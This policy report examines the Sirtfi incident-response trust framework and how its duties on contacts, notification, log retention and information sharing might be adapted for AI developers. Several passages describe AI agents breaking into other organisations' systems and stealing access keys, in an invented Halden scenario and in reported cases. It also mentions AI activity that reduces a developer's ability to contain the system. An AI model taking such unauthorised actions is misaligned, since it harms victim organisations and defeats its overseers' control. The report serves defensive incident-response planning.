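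But Westbrook's records go back only to 31 March, three days after the attacker's last visit, so its administrator can't tell which other users the attacker impersonated or which other services he entered. IR3 requires notice to members that an investigation suggests are involved, and the evidence here points only to the archive. Westbrook has kept all sixteen promises without notifying the other services.

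Westbrook could still send the attacker's address to every service its users are known to visit, and the services that had kept their own March records could look for it. A conscientious administrator would send it, but Sirtfi does not clearly require them to.

Slow patching let the attacker in for longer, but the short retention period harmed the response more. Northfield was also vulnerable for two days after the patch came out, and it too would have found nothing if it had kept only two weeks of records, as Westbrook did. A 90-day minimum retention period would have preserved the whole trail at both universities. Before the incident, the archive's administrator could not distinguish the two universities because their metadata entries carried the same mark.

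### The case for a low bar

Sirtfi's designers had reasons to accept members like Westbrook. REFEDS argues that every entity should take part for federated incident response to succeed. An attacker can pass through any organisation, including those with one overworked administrator. A strict logging rule might have kept Westbrook out, leaving the archive with no contact there and no promise of an answer.

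Adoption is low outside InCommon, so easy requirements have not been enough to produce wide coverage. But they probably made InCommon's mandate possible, because the federation had trouble getting thousands of systems to acknowledge even sixteen mild statements.

The designers also doubted that one set of numbers could suit everybody, a view that goes back to the SCI document by Kelsey and colleagues. This is a fair argument for patching, since a university may have good reason not to interrupt logins during examinations, and fixing a flaw in a rarely used feature can wait.

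It is much weaker for logs. Westbrook weighs its own risks when it decides how long to keep login records, but much of the benefit of keeping them goes to the services its users visit. Storage cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, because a year's records, at 50,000 logins a day and a kilobyte each, take up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Privacy law is a better reason for short retention, and EGI allows for it by making its minimum periods subject to local law.

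Members could also set their own response times and log retention periods and publish them. The older SCI framework required each network to give expected response times for critical situations along with its security contacts, and to specify how long it kept logs. Sirtfi dropped both requirements. Had it kept the one on logs, the archive could have seen that Westbrook's records lasted two weeks, and Westbrook could still have joined. An attacker could read the same figure and stay inactive for fifteen days, so members might prefer to share it only with each other. This seems a better compromise than disclosing nothing, and it would have taken Westbrook very little effort.

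Research infrastructures can add stricter rules. EOSC makes Sirtfi the first item in its security baseline, then adds duties to keep records for at least 180 days and to join in drills. However, the baseline binds services, login proxies (systems that pass on logins from elsewhere) and identity providers that connect directly. A university whose users arrive through a proxy has no direct duty to keep its records that long.

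Vague wording also makes enforcement harder. SAFIRE, South Africa's identity federation, had always required members to follow good security practice, including patching, under its participation agreement, but it acknowledged in 2025 that it had not actively enforced this. That July it began asking identity providers to state which software versions they ran. Someone can compare a version number with a list of known flaws, which is easier than agreeing on what counts as "timely" patching.

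### A translation for AI developers

Sirtfi contains nothing about AI, and the translation in this table is this report's own reading.

| Sirtfi | Possible equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| OS4 | Revoke any credential an agent holds or has obtained, and ask the issuer to revoke those the developer does not control |
| OS6 | Give staff on duty the authority to stop a training or evaluation run |
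| IR3 | Warn other members whose systems an agent appears to have reached |
| TR1 | Trace outbound traffic to a particular agent run, and keep the agent's transcripts |
| TR2 | Keep transcripts and connection records for a stated period |
| UR1 and UR2 | Set written limits on what each run may access, and make sure the staff who start runs know them |

Traceability would probably take the most work. Suppose a hosting platform reports an attempted break-in at 02:14 from a developer's network address, which a thousand agents were sharing. To identify the agent responsible, the developer needs a record of each outbound connection's time, destination and originating machine, and a record of which run was using that machine. It can then read the run's transcript, which records the agent's instructions, outputs and actions, to find out what else the agent reached.

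GÉANT's guidance on the SCI framework recommends logging all network connections, including failed ones, and copying the logs to a central store so that attackers cannot alter them. The central copy matters especially for agents, which may control the machine they run on.

Each run would also need a person responsible for it. Sirtfi requires only identifiers for "actors", so an AI framework should probably restore the rule in the SCI footnote on software agents. Otherwise the developer may identify the run within minutes but then take hours to find someone who knows what it was meant to do.

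Authority to stop a run is more contentious than authority to suspend a login, because stopping a large training run may leave thousands of processors idle and delay a product, while suspending the physicist inconveniences one person. If the staff on duty must first find an executive to approve it, they do not have the "sufficient authority" that OS6 requires. Stopping a run carelessly can also destroy evidence. EGI tells its computing centres to isolate compromised machines from the network, if possible, and save a copy of their state, and forbids them to reboot the machines or turn them off. A similar procedure would suit an agent, with staff cutting off its network access and saving its state before ending the run.

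Revoking a shared credential requires cooperation from whoever issued it. A developer can revoke the keys to its own systems, but if an agent has stolen a platform's access key, as happened at Hugging Face, only the platform can revoke it. OS4 at one organisation therefore depends on IR2 at another.

The meaning of "timely" would also need attention. EGI requires a report within four hours of discovery, but its deadlines normally count local working hours. A centre that discovers an incident at five on a Friday afternoon may therefore have until Monday lunchtime to report it, and an agent can do a lot in that time.

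Some AI incidents have no counterpart in Sirtfi, whose assertions assume that someone has gained unauthorised access. For example, a chatbot might give a paying customer accurate instructions for making a poison. The account is genuine, the access is authorised and the logs are complete, so there is no intrusion to detect under OS3. Suspending the customer under OS4 would not stop the model from giving other customers the same answer. Retraining the model or adding a filter may help, but a developer cannot install either like a patch and consider the problem fixed.

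IR3 does not fit this case either. The organisations that most need a warning may be other developers whose models respond to the same request in the same way. They are not involved in the incident, so a duty to notify those involved would not cover them.

A developer can withdraw its own service, but if it has published a model's weights, the files that anyone can download to run the model, it cannot suspend or repair copies that other people already run. Sirtfi's members also make their promises only to each other. A similar framework limited to developers, evaluators and hosting platforms would create no duty to warn a government health portal if an agent had entered it.

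## Security contacts and the duty to notify

The only means Sirtfi provides for members to find each other when they need help is the contact entry in the federation metadata. *A Security Incident Response Trust Framework for Federated Identity (Sirtfi) Version 2* (2022) requires only a name, which may be a function such as "Security Operations", and an e-mail address. A telephone number is optional.

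Members must keep mail to their security contact address out of public archives. Many academic teams work through mailing lists, and some lists publish every message on the web, where an attacker could learn that they had been detected.

The security contact address may belong to another organisation, such as the company that runs a college's login system. This helps a college with no security staff, but it adds a step, because the company may be able to suspend a professor's account without knowing who at the college can approve the suspension.

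Registrars may test whether a contact responds, but Sirtfi does not require them to. An address can therefore stop working and stay in the metadata until someone needs it.

### What sets off each duty

Sirtfi's duties to other members start at different times. A member publishes its contact when its federation asks for one (IR1), normally long before any incident. It must answer when another participant asks for help (IR2) and work with affected participants while the incident lasts (IR4). Only the duty to notify (IR3) requires a member to approach others unprompted during an incident. It applies once the member's investigation suggests that other participants are involved.

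A member can therefore miss an intrusion and warn nobody without breaking its promise. It can also notice an intrusion but fail to see where else the attacker went.

How much a member can see depends on its role. In the Northfield case, the cluster administrator fulfils the duty to notify with one e-mail to the university. Most of the notifying then falls to Northfield, which has records of the thief's other visits. If Northfield suspends the login without checking those records, nobody warns the archive or the wiki. IR3 also covers only participants in Sirtfi. If the wiki lacks the Sirtfi mark, as about two-thirds of the entities in eduGAIN do, Northfield has no duty under Sirtfi to warn it.

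InCommon's members, most of whom joined under version 1, have a weaker duty to notify. Internet2, which runs InCommon, asks a participant that discovers an incident to "strive to notify" affected parties as far as its policies, the law and its resources allow. A busy security officer could cite limited resources to justify almost any failure to notify.

According to EGI's *How to report a security incident*, a computing centre sends a short warning to the central response team as soon as it suspects an incident. It does not have to work out who else is involved first. In most cases the team forwards the warning unchanged to every security contact in the infrastructure. This produces some unnecessary mail, but the centres can then search their own records for the same attacker.

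### Noticing the incident

Skilled teams can miss an intrusion even when they know a drill is under way. In March 2020, EGI and OSG, a network of American computing centres, ran a joint exercise in which a harmless "attacker" planted a job at a site on each side. *EGI OSG Security drill* (2020) praises both teams' technical skills. The organisers nevertheless extended the exercise from four hours to seven days. The British site took three days to detect the job and could not track it. Fermilab, near Chicago, did not detect the malicious download at all, so a rule like IR3 would not have required it to warn anyone.

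Responders can also identify the wrong culprit. *Assessment of the incident response processes in a Distributed Infrastructure* (2019), by EGI's central response team, EGI CSIRT, gives the timeline of a larger drill with LHCb, one of the experiments at CERN. The organisers sent out malicious jobs on 11 March, and a site first reported unusual activity two days later. At 15:15 on 15 March the sites received a general warning, and within five minutes some of them had suspended the account that seemed to be responsible. An hour later they saw that they had in effect suspended LHCb, because the account submitted work for the whole experiment.

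This mistake would be easy to repeat with AI agents because many of them may share one credential or network address. A victim that blocks the shared address may cut off hundreds of harmless agents, and the developer still has to find the one that caused the trouble.

InCommon's 2023 exercise showed how warnings can lose information as they pass between organisations. Two simulated attackers were active at once, and services received messages about them from several identity providers. About half the players failed to combine two related messages, so some of the attackers' network addresses never reached the next group. Lewis (2023), in *SIRTFI Exercise Working Group End of 2023 Report*, attributed this partly to loose timing in the script, but messages in real incidents do not arrive in a helpful order either.

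### Whether contacts answer

The simplest way to test a contact is to write to it and see who responds. eduGAIN has tested its member federations this way around the end of most years since 2020, and the table includes its results (eduGAIN, 2020, 2021, 2022, 2023, 2025). EGI tests the contacts of its computing centres, and Brillault (2020) reported the second infrastructure-wide test in *EGI-CSIRT Operational Security*. A GÉANT register also lists a test by the IGTF, an association of bodies that issue digital certificates to researchers.

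| Test | Contacts | What the recipient had to do | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| eduGAIN, December 2020 | 28 | React to a message | 86%, all within 10 hours |
| eduGAIN, December 2021 | 37 | React to a message | 81%, all within 3 days |
| eduGAIN, December 2022 | 47 | React to a message | 81% within 5 days |
| eduGAIN, December 2023 | 48 | Follow a link | 75% within 5 days |
| eduGAIN, November–December 2025 | 61 | Follow a link and solve a sum | 59% within 7 days |
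| EGI CSIRT, 2018 | 272 | Follow a link | 79% within 4 hours, 86% within a day, 96% after a week or more |
| GÉANT's register, IGTF, October 2019 | About 90 | Reply by e-mail | 82% within a working day |
| Brillault, EGI, April 2020 | 261 | Follow a link | 91% within a week |

The eduGAIN tests went to the federations' own security teams, which are supposed to help when a university or service does not answer. They did not directly test the thousands of contacts that Sirtfi members publish. Members might do worse, since running a federation is the operator's main job but not theirs.

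Federations new to the test in 2025 answered at about the same rate as the others, so they do not seem to explain that year's fall to 59%. According to the lists of participants, 14 of the 61 federations had not been in the 2023 test. Eight of those 14 answered, as did 28 of the other 47, which puts both groups just under 60%. eduGAIN had made the contact compulsory for federations that year, but these figures give little sign that the new entrants had supplied an address just to satisfy the rule. The federations that did not answer included the UK federation and the Australian Access Federation, neither of which was new.

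The sum is a more likely cause, as eduGAIN suggested. Some mail filters open links automatically to check them for malware, and a test that counts clicks can wrongly record these as human responses. In EGI's 2018 test, 23 of the 272 contacts clicked within a minute, and some of those clicks may have been automatic. If eduGAIN's earlier tests counted such clicks too, their figures were too high. But a message that asks a security officer to follow a link and do a sum also looks like a scam, so some may have deleted it. A plain request for a reply, as in the IGTF's test, would avoid both problems.

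EGI probably does better because it has more power over its members. Its policies let the central team enforce its requests, and its operations staff help repair broken contacts. The failures it identified in 2020 were mostly trivial: one centre had no contact, one had an outdated contact, and three had trouble with their mail. An annual test would reveal such failures before an incident, but the 2020 test came two years after the previous one.

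Trusted Introducer tests more often. By August 2019 it was running reaction tests three times a year for its 363 teams, each of which had to follow a link using a valid digital certificate. Requiring the certificate makes an automatic click much less likely to count as a response. Only participating teams can see the results, so outsiders cannot compare them with eduGAIN's.

Accredited teams must also report a change of contact within two weeks and confirm their information at least every four months, under the OpenCSIRT Foundation's *Invitation Package for TI "Accredited" Status* (2025). If a team ignores the reminders and then a formal notice, Trusted Introducer suspends it and tells all the other teams. Sirtfi has nothing like this, and adding it would probably be the easiest improvement available.

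### Answering a test and handling an incident

A prompt reply to a test does not show that the recipient can do anything about an incident. GÉANT's register grades tests by depth. The shallowest require only that the mail doesn't bounce. Deeper tests require an automatic reply, an answer from any human, or an answer from someone who understands the subject, and the deepest require a team that can investigate and resolve the problem. Most of the tests in the table require at most an answer from any human.

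In July 2017, an EGI exercise tested whether centres would acknowledge a message and then how they would respond to a simulated incident. Gabriel (2017) reported in *Operational Security Update* that all twelve participating centres acknowledged the message within 24 hours, eight of them within one hour. The organisers then ran machines at the centres that imitated cryptocurrency mining and an attack on another network. Two centres noticed and reported the activity. EGI's team warned the rest at 20:01 on a Tuesday and expected replies within four office hours.

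Seven other centres appear in the preliminary results. Three replied that evening or within four hours, and four took more than two days. The four slower centres had all passed the contact test, two of them in under an hour. It was the July holiday season, and one centre had already announced that it was short of staff, but attacks can happen then too. Two centres outside the exercise checked their own logs and replied within fifty minutes.

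The most instructive exercise for Sirtfi is an older one, from February 2018. AARC, a European project on logins for research, simulated a stolen account at INFN, the Italian nuclear physics institute, to see how much responders could do with the published contacts but no agreed procedure. The "thief" used a certificate service at Nikhef in Amsterdam, an online marketplace at CERN, and a service at LIGO. *Incident Simulation Report* (Short, Neilson and Groep, 2018) records what happened.

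The response went well on the first morning. Nikhef learned of the suspicious activity at 09:05 on Monday and wrote to INFN's contact at 10:12. By 11:29, the Italian federation's operator had reported that the account had a new password.

At 16:43 Nikhef asked whether the thief had visited any other services. Short and colleagues thought that, without this question, the incident might have stayed between the two organisations. INFN's contact wrote to CERN and LIGO at 10:40 the next morning, and CERN's team began to investigate almost four hours later. The team wanted a digitally signed message first. It also complained that nobody had notified it officially and that the sender had picked the wrong contact from the several in CERN's entry. It confirmed the incident at 17:07, 32 hours after Nikhef's first alert.

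Version 1 of Sirtfi was then in force, so INFN had no duty to look for other victims. IR3 now addresses this, at least once an investigation points to other victims. It does not specify which of several contacts to use or what counts as official notice.

Nobody was in charge either. Participants kept asking how to proceed, and some did not know that INFN had already secured the account. eduGAIN's support staff volunteered to coordinate on Wednesday afternoon, discovered on Thursday that they lacked the tools, and spent part of Friday trying to set up encrypted messages with an American partner whose software was incompatible. One participant said they would probably have recommended blocking eduGAIN altogether in a real incident. The participants were volunteers who already supported the idea, so an average group might have done worse.

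InCommon has run exercises with Sirtfi contacts every November since 2022. Lewis (2022) described the first in *SIRTFI Exercise Planning Working Group End of 2022 After Action Report*. Seventeen organisations volunteered, but the organisers dropped five because the people those organisations had named stopped answering, and two more mainly because of incomplete forms. Of the remaining ten, one discovered that it had published the wrong address. At another, mail to the contact opened a ticket, but the system had stopped alerting anyone. Ten volunteers are too few to estimate a failure rate, but two had broken contacts even though the federation requires a contact.

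Finding the right contact was also hard. In 2023 some players searched by the name of the university and reached the wrong security team, because large institutions have several entries with different contacts. The search tool returned nothing for "New Hampshire" and labelled security contacts as "other". Only about half of the sixteen organisations remembered to tell InCommon's own security team, which could have combined their separate reports.

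A later exercise had fifteen teams (Lewis, 2024, *Story-Driven Scenarios Offer Dynamic Environment*), and one after that had thirteen. In the 2025 exercise, InCommon's security contact brought the affected teams together, but *In Federation Security Incidents, You Alone Are Not Enough* (Lewis, 2025) found teams reluctant to share information because they were not used to talking to outsiders. *Bridging Federated Incident Response Gaps Through InCommon's SIRTFI Exercise* (Roy and Boateng, 2026) added that the staff who run logins and the staff who handle break-ins often belong to separate teams within an organisation, so an outsider's message may reach only one of them.

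### Ten organisations and a coordinator

The more organisations an incident affects, the more likely it is that at least one will not answer a warning, even if each has a good security contact. Suppose an attacker has entered ten organisations, and each answers a warning with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all ten answer is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. On average nine will answer, but about two times in three at least one will not, and the attacker may still be inside that organisation.

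The figure of 0.9 is generous for an urgent case. In EGI's 2018 test, 79% of contacts responded within four hours. At that rate, ten contacts would all respond in time about once in eleven attempts. At the 59% rate in eduGAIN's latest test, they would do so about once in two hundred. Failures are correlated, because a public holiday can silence several teams at once. This makes both a complete set of answers and several simultaneous failures more likely than the calculation suggests.

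A coordinator that has telephone numbers, or knows someone at the federation who does, may reach eight in ten of the organisations that ignored the first message. Each of the ten organisations then has a 0.98 probability of answering, and the probability that all ten answer is about 0.82. E-mail alone would achieve a similar result only if every contact answered as reliably as the best-run response teams.

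Someone also has to track who has answered. In the AARC simulation, participants had only partial information, scattered over long e-mail threads, and several asked afterwards for a central eduGAIN response team. One now exists, and it aims to answer requests within four office hours and make sure that all affected parties receive timely warnings and support (eduGAIN, 2023).

AARC proposed passing messages along a chain, in which a member tells its own federation, the federation tells eduGAIN, and eduGAIN tells the other federation, which tells its member. Each person then hears from someone they know. One participant in the simulation said that they were comfortable with their own federation but might not have been with a stranger's. But the chain needs four messages. If each has a 0.9 probability of getting through, the warning has about a 0.66 probability of arriving, which is worse than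 a single direct e-mail. It is more sensible for the coordinator to write directly to the affected member and copy in the federations, so that they can follow up if the member does not answer.

Coordination also requires staff. In a March 2023 exercise, EGI had to deal with 58 computing centres and three partner organisations. Kouřil and Gabriel, in *Simulation of a large-scale security incident*, reported that two people did all the coordinating and assessed the replies, which they called "heavily understaffed". They recommended daily meetings between the organisations. Sirtfi does not assign this coordinating role to anyone, so a framework that copied only its text would need to arrange for coordinators separately.

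### Warning organisations that have promised nothing

Two studies from 2016 give some idea of how security contacts perform without a trust framework. In both, researchers warned strangers about flaws in their systems and did not warn a comparison group.

For *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues tried to notify the owners of more than 44,000 vulnerable websites. They sent 35,832 reports, of which recipients opened only 2,064 (5.8%). Owners who read the report fixed the problem about 40% of the time. Most notifications therefore failed because they did not reach the owner.

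*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) compared different recipients and wordings for vulnerability notifications. Detailed messages sent directly to the contact listed in the public register of network addresses worked best, ahead of messages sent through national response teams. Most recipients still did nothing, and repeating the message did not help. This is another reason for a coordinator to telephone or find someone else to ask instead of sending the same e-mail again.

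Sirtfi contacts did much better in the exercises than the website owners did, but the two groups are not directly comparable. The volunteers expected a message, whereas the website owners had no reason to trust a stranger. A warning about a flaw is also less urgent than news of an intruder in the system.

Organisations outside a federation can publish a contact in a file called security.txt at a standard place on their website. *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure* (Foudil and Shafranovich, 2022) defines the format. The file must contain a contact and an expiry date, so readers can tell when nobody has maintained it. Sirtfi entries have no such date. However, publishing the file does not commit an organisation to answering, and the file is mainly for receiving reports of flaws.

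### Whom to call at an AI developer

The contacts AI developers have published were mostly meant for researchers. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023, it took reports of security flaws through Bugcrowd, a company that runs such programmes, and directed people with complaints about what its models said to a separate form. Anthropic, in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (2024), gave an e-mail address for concerns about model safety and had a separate policy for reporting security flaws.

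Dividing reports in this way is reasonable when the problem is a leaking database or a successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards). It works badly when an agent has broken into a hospital's network. The hospital's administrator could call this either a security incident or bad model behaviour. Neither announcement offered a way to reach someone who could stop a running model. A report may eventually reach such a person, but the people who assess bug reports may have no authority over training runs.

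An AI framework would therefore need a third kind of contact, for an incident in progress. Besides a function and an e-mail address, the entry should include a telephone number that someone with the authority to stop a run answers at night, because answers by e-mail were slow to arrive in the exercises. It should also list what the caller needs to supply, probably the time, the network addresses and any account the agent used, so that the developer can find the run.

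The contact would mostly help victims who already suspect a particular developer. For warnings from developers to victims, the trigger in IR3 would be as much of a problem as it is for universities. OpenAI did not identify its agent's June breach of the Australian health-statistics portal until August, so a framework like Sirtfi would not have required OpenAI to notify the portal before then, even if the framework had included it. To warn victims early, a developer has to look for its agents' intrusions by reading the connection records and transcripts it already keeps.

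Developers could test these contacts more thoroughly than eduGAIN does. With management's consent, a tester could start a harmless agent at the developer's site, phone the published number posing as a victim, and time how long the agent takes to stop. A few dozen organisations could do this twice a year. If the call ended in a ticket queue, they would find out before a real incident.

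## Handling rules for shared information and why members hold back

An organisation that has found the right contact must still decide how much to share. A useful warning may name a customer, describe an unfixed flaw, or admit a mistake, and the sender can't take it back. Sirtfi deals with this mainly through IR6, its assertion on the Traffic Light Protocol.

### One notice under each label

FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels, and a stricter variant of one of them, that set how far recipients may share information. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adopted the current version, 2.0, in November 2022, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*.

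In an invented example, an AI developer called Halden discovers that one of its agents has broken into Quayside, a platform that hosts models for other companies. Halden e-mails Quayside's security officer the time of the break-in, the agent's network address and the identity of the customer whose access key the agent stole. Halden also admits that a badly configured test let the agent onto the internet.

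| Label | Who may receive the notice | What Quayside's officer may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only | Act on it herself, without telling the engineer who revokes keys |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Tell the engineer, but not the customer |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need to know | Also warn the customer, and others whose models the agent could reach |
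| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | Also send it to other platforms, which can search their logs for the address |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Publish it |

An anxious lawyer at Halden might choose RED, which would leave the stolen key working until the officer got permission to tell a colleague. Labelling each part of the notice separately would be better. A sender puts the label directly before the text it covers and can mark where that text ends, so Halden could label the address and the time GREEN, the customer's name AMBER, and the account of its failed test AMBER+STRICT.

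Information marked GREEN can reach more people than the sender expects. If nobody has defined the "community", the default in FIRST's text is the cybersecurity and defence community, which is very large. "Organisation" can also include all the members of an information-sharing body. A framework for AI developers would need to define both words before anyone sends a notice.

### What a label cannot do

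TLP is a convention. FIRST's text makes the sender responsible for ensuring that recipients understand the labels, but it sets no penalty for ignoring them. If Quayside's officer forwards an AMBER notice to a journalist, Halden can complain and stop trusting her. To sue, it would probably need something more, such as a confidentiality agreement or membership terms that oblige Quayside to follow the labels.

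The labels also do little to restrict how readers use what they learn. If the recipient were a rival developer, its security chief could read about Halden's failed test and move up her company's product launch without forwarding any of the information. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers this separately, through rules on permitted uses.

TLP also does not set rules for encryption or storage, and FIRST does not intend it to affect freedom-of-information laws. A public university may therefore have to release a notice marked RED under those laws. The protocol does not define how labels work in automated exchanges either, which matters if responders want warnings to travel as fast as AI agents do.

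### When silence pays

A label reduces the harm a notice can do to its sender, but the sender may still prefer not to write the notice. Suppose six organisations form a sharing group, and each has one incident a year to report. A report is worth 1 to each of the other five, because they can look for the same attacker. The reporter loses 2 in staff time, legal exposure and embarrassment.

If all six members report, each receives 5, loses 2 by reporting and nets 3. A member that stays silent while the rest report keeps the whole 5. If nobody reports, everyone gets 0. A member does better by 2 if it stays silent, whatever the others do, so members who consider only the current year will all stay silent, even though all of them would be better off if they all reported.

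Repeated dealings can solve this. Suppose the group expels anyone it catches withholding, and let δ be the present value of a benefit of 1 next year. A member that always reports gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A member that withholds gets 5 this year and nothing afterwards, while a member that reports gets 3 every year. If a member values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, reporting is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, which is at least 5 when δ is at least 0.4. Most companies value next year at far more than 40% of this one, so a group that could see every incident should have little trouble getting its members to report.

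Real groups can't reliably detect withholding, because a member that conceals an intrusion looks just like a member that hasn't had one. Suppose the group catches a withholder with probability p each year. A member that always withholds then remains each year with probability 1 − p, so it expects 5/(1 − δ(1 − p)) in total. A member that always reports expects 3/(1 − δ), so reporting is now at least as good as withholding when δ is at least 2/(2 + 3p).

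| Chance of catching a withholder each year | Lowest δ at which reporting pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.87 |
| 0% | Reporting never pays |

In the last row a silent member collects 5 every year and an honest one collects 3, so patience makes no difference.

AI developers are probably near the bottom of the table when their own agents cause the incident, since victims often cannot trace an agent to its developer. Anything that lets outsiders see the developer's records would raise p. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to give independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access to AI companies. Their purpose would be to check safety practices, but they might also notice an incident that the company had not reported.

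The model also assumes, optimistically, that the group will carry out its threat. If the group expels a member for withholding one report, it loses all that member's later reports and, in incident response, perhaps a contact that victims need. InCommon kept entities that had not acknowledged Sirtfi for a similar reason. A member that expects such leniency has less reason to report.

Members also differ in what they gain. If a developer with an excellent security team learns so much on its own that each outside report is worth only 0.4 to it, five reports are worth 2, which equals what it loses by sharing its own. Expulsion would leave that developer no worse off, yet the other members might want its reports most.

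Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) showed in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* that sharing information can lower the cost of reaching a given level of security, but that without suitable incentives each firm will try to free-ride on the others and refuse to share.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) were more hopeful about rivals in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, sharing is worth more when firms' products are closer substitutes, and larger firms benefit more from it. By that reasoning, AI developers have a lot to gain from a sharing group because their products are close substitutes. This is a good argument for setting one up, but it doesn't help the group notice when a member withholds information.

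### Automated Indicator Sharing

The United States government has run a large trial of voluntary sharing, called Automated Indicator Sharing, since 2016. Companies and agencies use this free service to exchange technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious network address, directly between their computers. They can receive these indicators without contributing any.

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, reported in 2020 that the number of participants had grown but few contributed. A 2024 report found that participation in 2022 had fallen to its lowest level since 2017, and that the volume of indicators had dropped by more than 90% in two years. This was partly because one federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns.

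The shortage of contributors matches the model's prediction for when members can receive information without sharing any. The collapse in volume is weaker evidence for the model because a large contributor left for its own reasons. Legal protection for sharing was in force throughout those years, so it was evidently not enough on its own to make companies contribute.

### The 2015 Act and its expiry dates

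In the model, the law changes the cost of reporting. If fear of lawsuits raised that cost from 2 to 4, a member would net only 1 when everyone reported. Even with perfect detection, reporting would then be worthwhile only if δ were at least 0.8.

In the United States, the main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It shields companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). People often call the Act "CISA", which is also the acronym of the separate Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

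The Act expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has since renewed it through short extensions, but it has lapsed between them. A stopgap funding bill in September 2026 moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). That was still the date on 23 November, when Bureaucracy Times published *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

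A long extension has support in both parties. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate version has no such provision. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, attributes the impasse to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and wants restrictions on the cybersecurity agency CISA that he says would protect free speech.

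The uncertainty seems to have done limited harm so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but that the Act's status may have discouraged organisations from starting. This is plausible, because existing members already have working habits and relationships, while a newcomer's lawyers would have to approve sharing under a law that may lapse within weeks. In a new group of AI developers, every member would need that approval.

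The Act may not cover every AI incident, even if Congress renews it. The agent's address and the method it used to enter Quayside look like ordinary threat indicators, but a warning that a certain prompt makes several companies' models explain how to make a poison is much harder to classify as one.

The Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary of a bill he sponsors, claims that current law has no equivalent protection for sharing information about AI threats. Daniel thought the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he too wanted Congress to add new ones, such as one for distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers.

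### Antitrust

Competitors who exchange information can attract antitrust suspicion because such exchanges may hide an agreement on prices or output. In a joint statement in April 2014, before Congress passed the 2015 Act, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covered technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, costs, output or business plans.

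Most of Halden's notice would be safe by this standard. It would become riskier if Halden added that it was postponing its next model until March and hoped others would do the same. The first statement would reveal a business plan, and the second would invite rivals to restrict output. Neither would help a recipient find the intruder, so Halden should leave both out.

Officials have shown little enthusiasm for a special antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any AI developer with concerns, and his department was considering new guidance.

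OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. An article in Just Security, however, argues that legal uncertainty deters useful collaboration. Guidance would only partly remove that uncertainty, because it does not bind private plaintiffs or the courts.

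The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill by Schiff and Banks (2026), would let companies exchange information or assistance about defined AI security risks without violating antitrust law. The risks include helping to develop biological or cyber weapons, disrupting critical infrastructure, and activity by an AI system that substantially reduces its developer's ability to contain it. The escape of Halden's agent might well qualify as one of these risks.

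The protection has several conditions:

- The companies must act in good faith, and no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they do may serve another purpose.
- A recipient must use the information for AI security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses.
- The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company that someone sues must prove that it met the test.
- Companies that want to delay or limit a model together must first notify the Justice Department in writing.

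TLP lacks a rule on how shared information may be used, and the condition on recipients would supply much of it. The burden of proof is less attractive, because a company might win only after paying for a long lawsuit.

The bill's larger limitation for incident response is that it covers only antitrust law. If Halden's agent had broken into a hospital, the bill would protect Halden against a claim that its warning to other developers was anticompetitive. It would not stop the hospital from suing over the break-in or using the warning as evidence. A developer deciding whether to report its own agent probably fears that kind of lawsuit more than an antitrust claim.

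The proposal was not yet law in November 2026. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, but by early November the Senate had not begun floor debate on the bill. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether safety cooperation needed any special protection.

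### Private meetings with the government

Another American protection covered conversations rather than data. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), created in 2006, brought government officials together with companies that run services such as water, power and telecommunications. It was exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires groups that advise federal agencies to open their meetings and papers to the public. Companies could therefore discuss weaknesses with officials and each other in private.

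DHS ended CIPAC in March 2025. FDD's *Threat Beat* (2026) reported warnings from industry and former officials that frank conversations had become rarer as a result. The 2015 Act could not fully replace CIPAC because the Act protects the sharing of threat data, while CIPAC protected joint discussions between several companies and the government.

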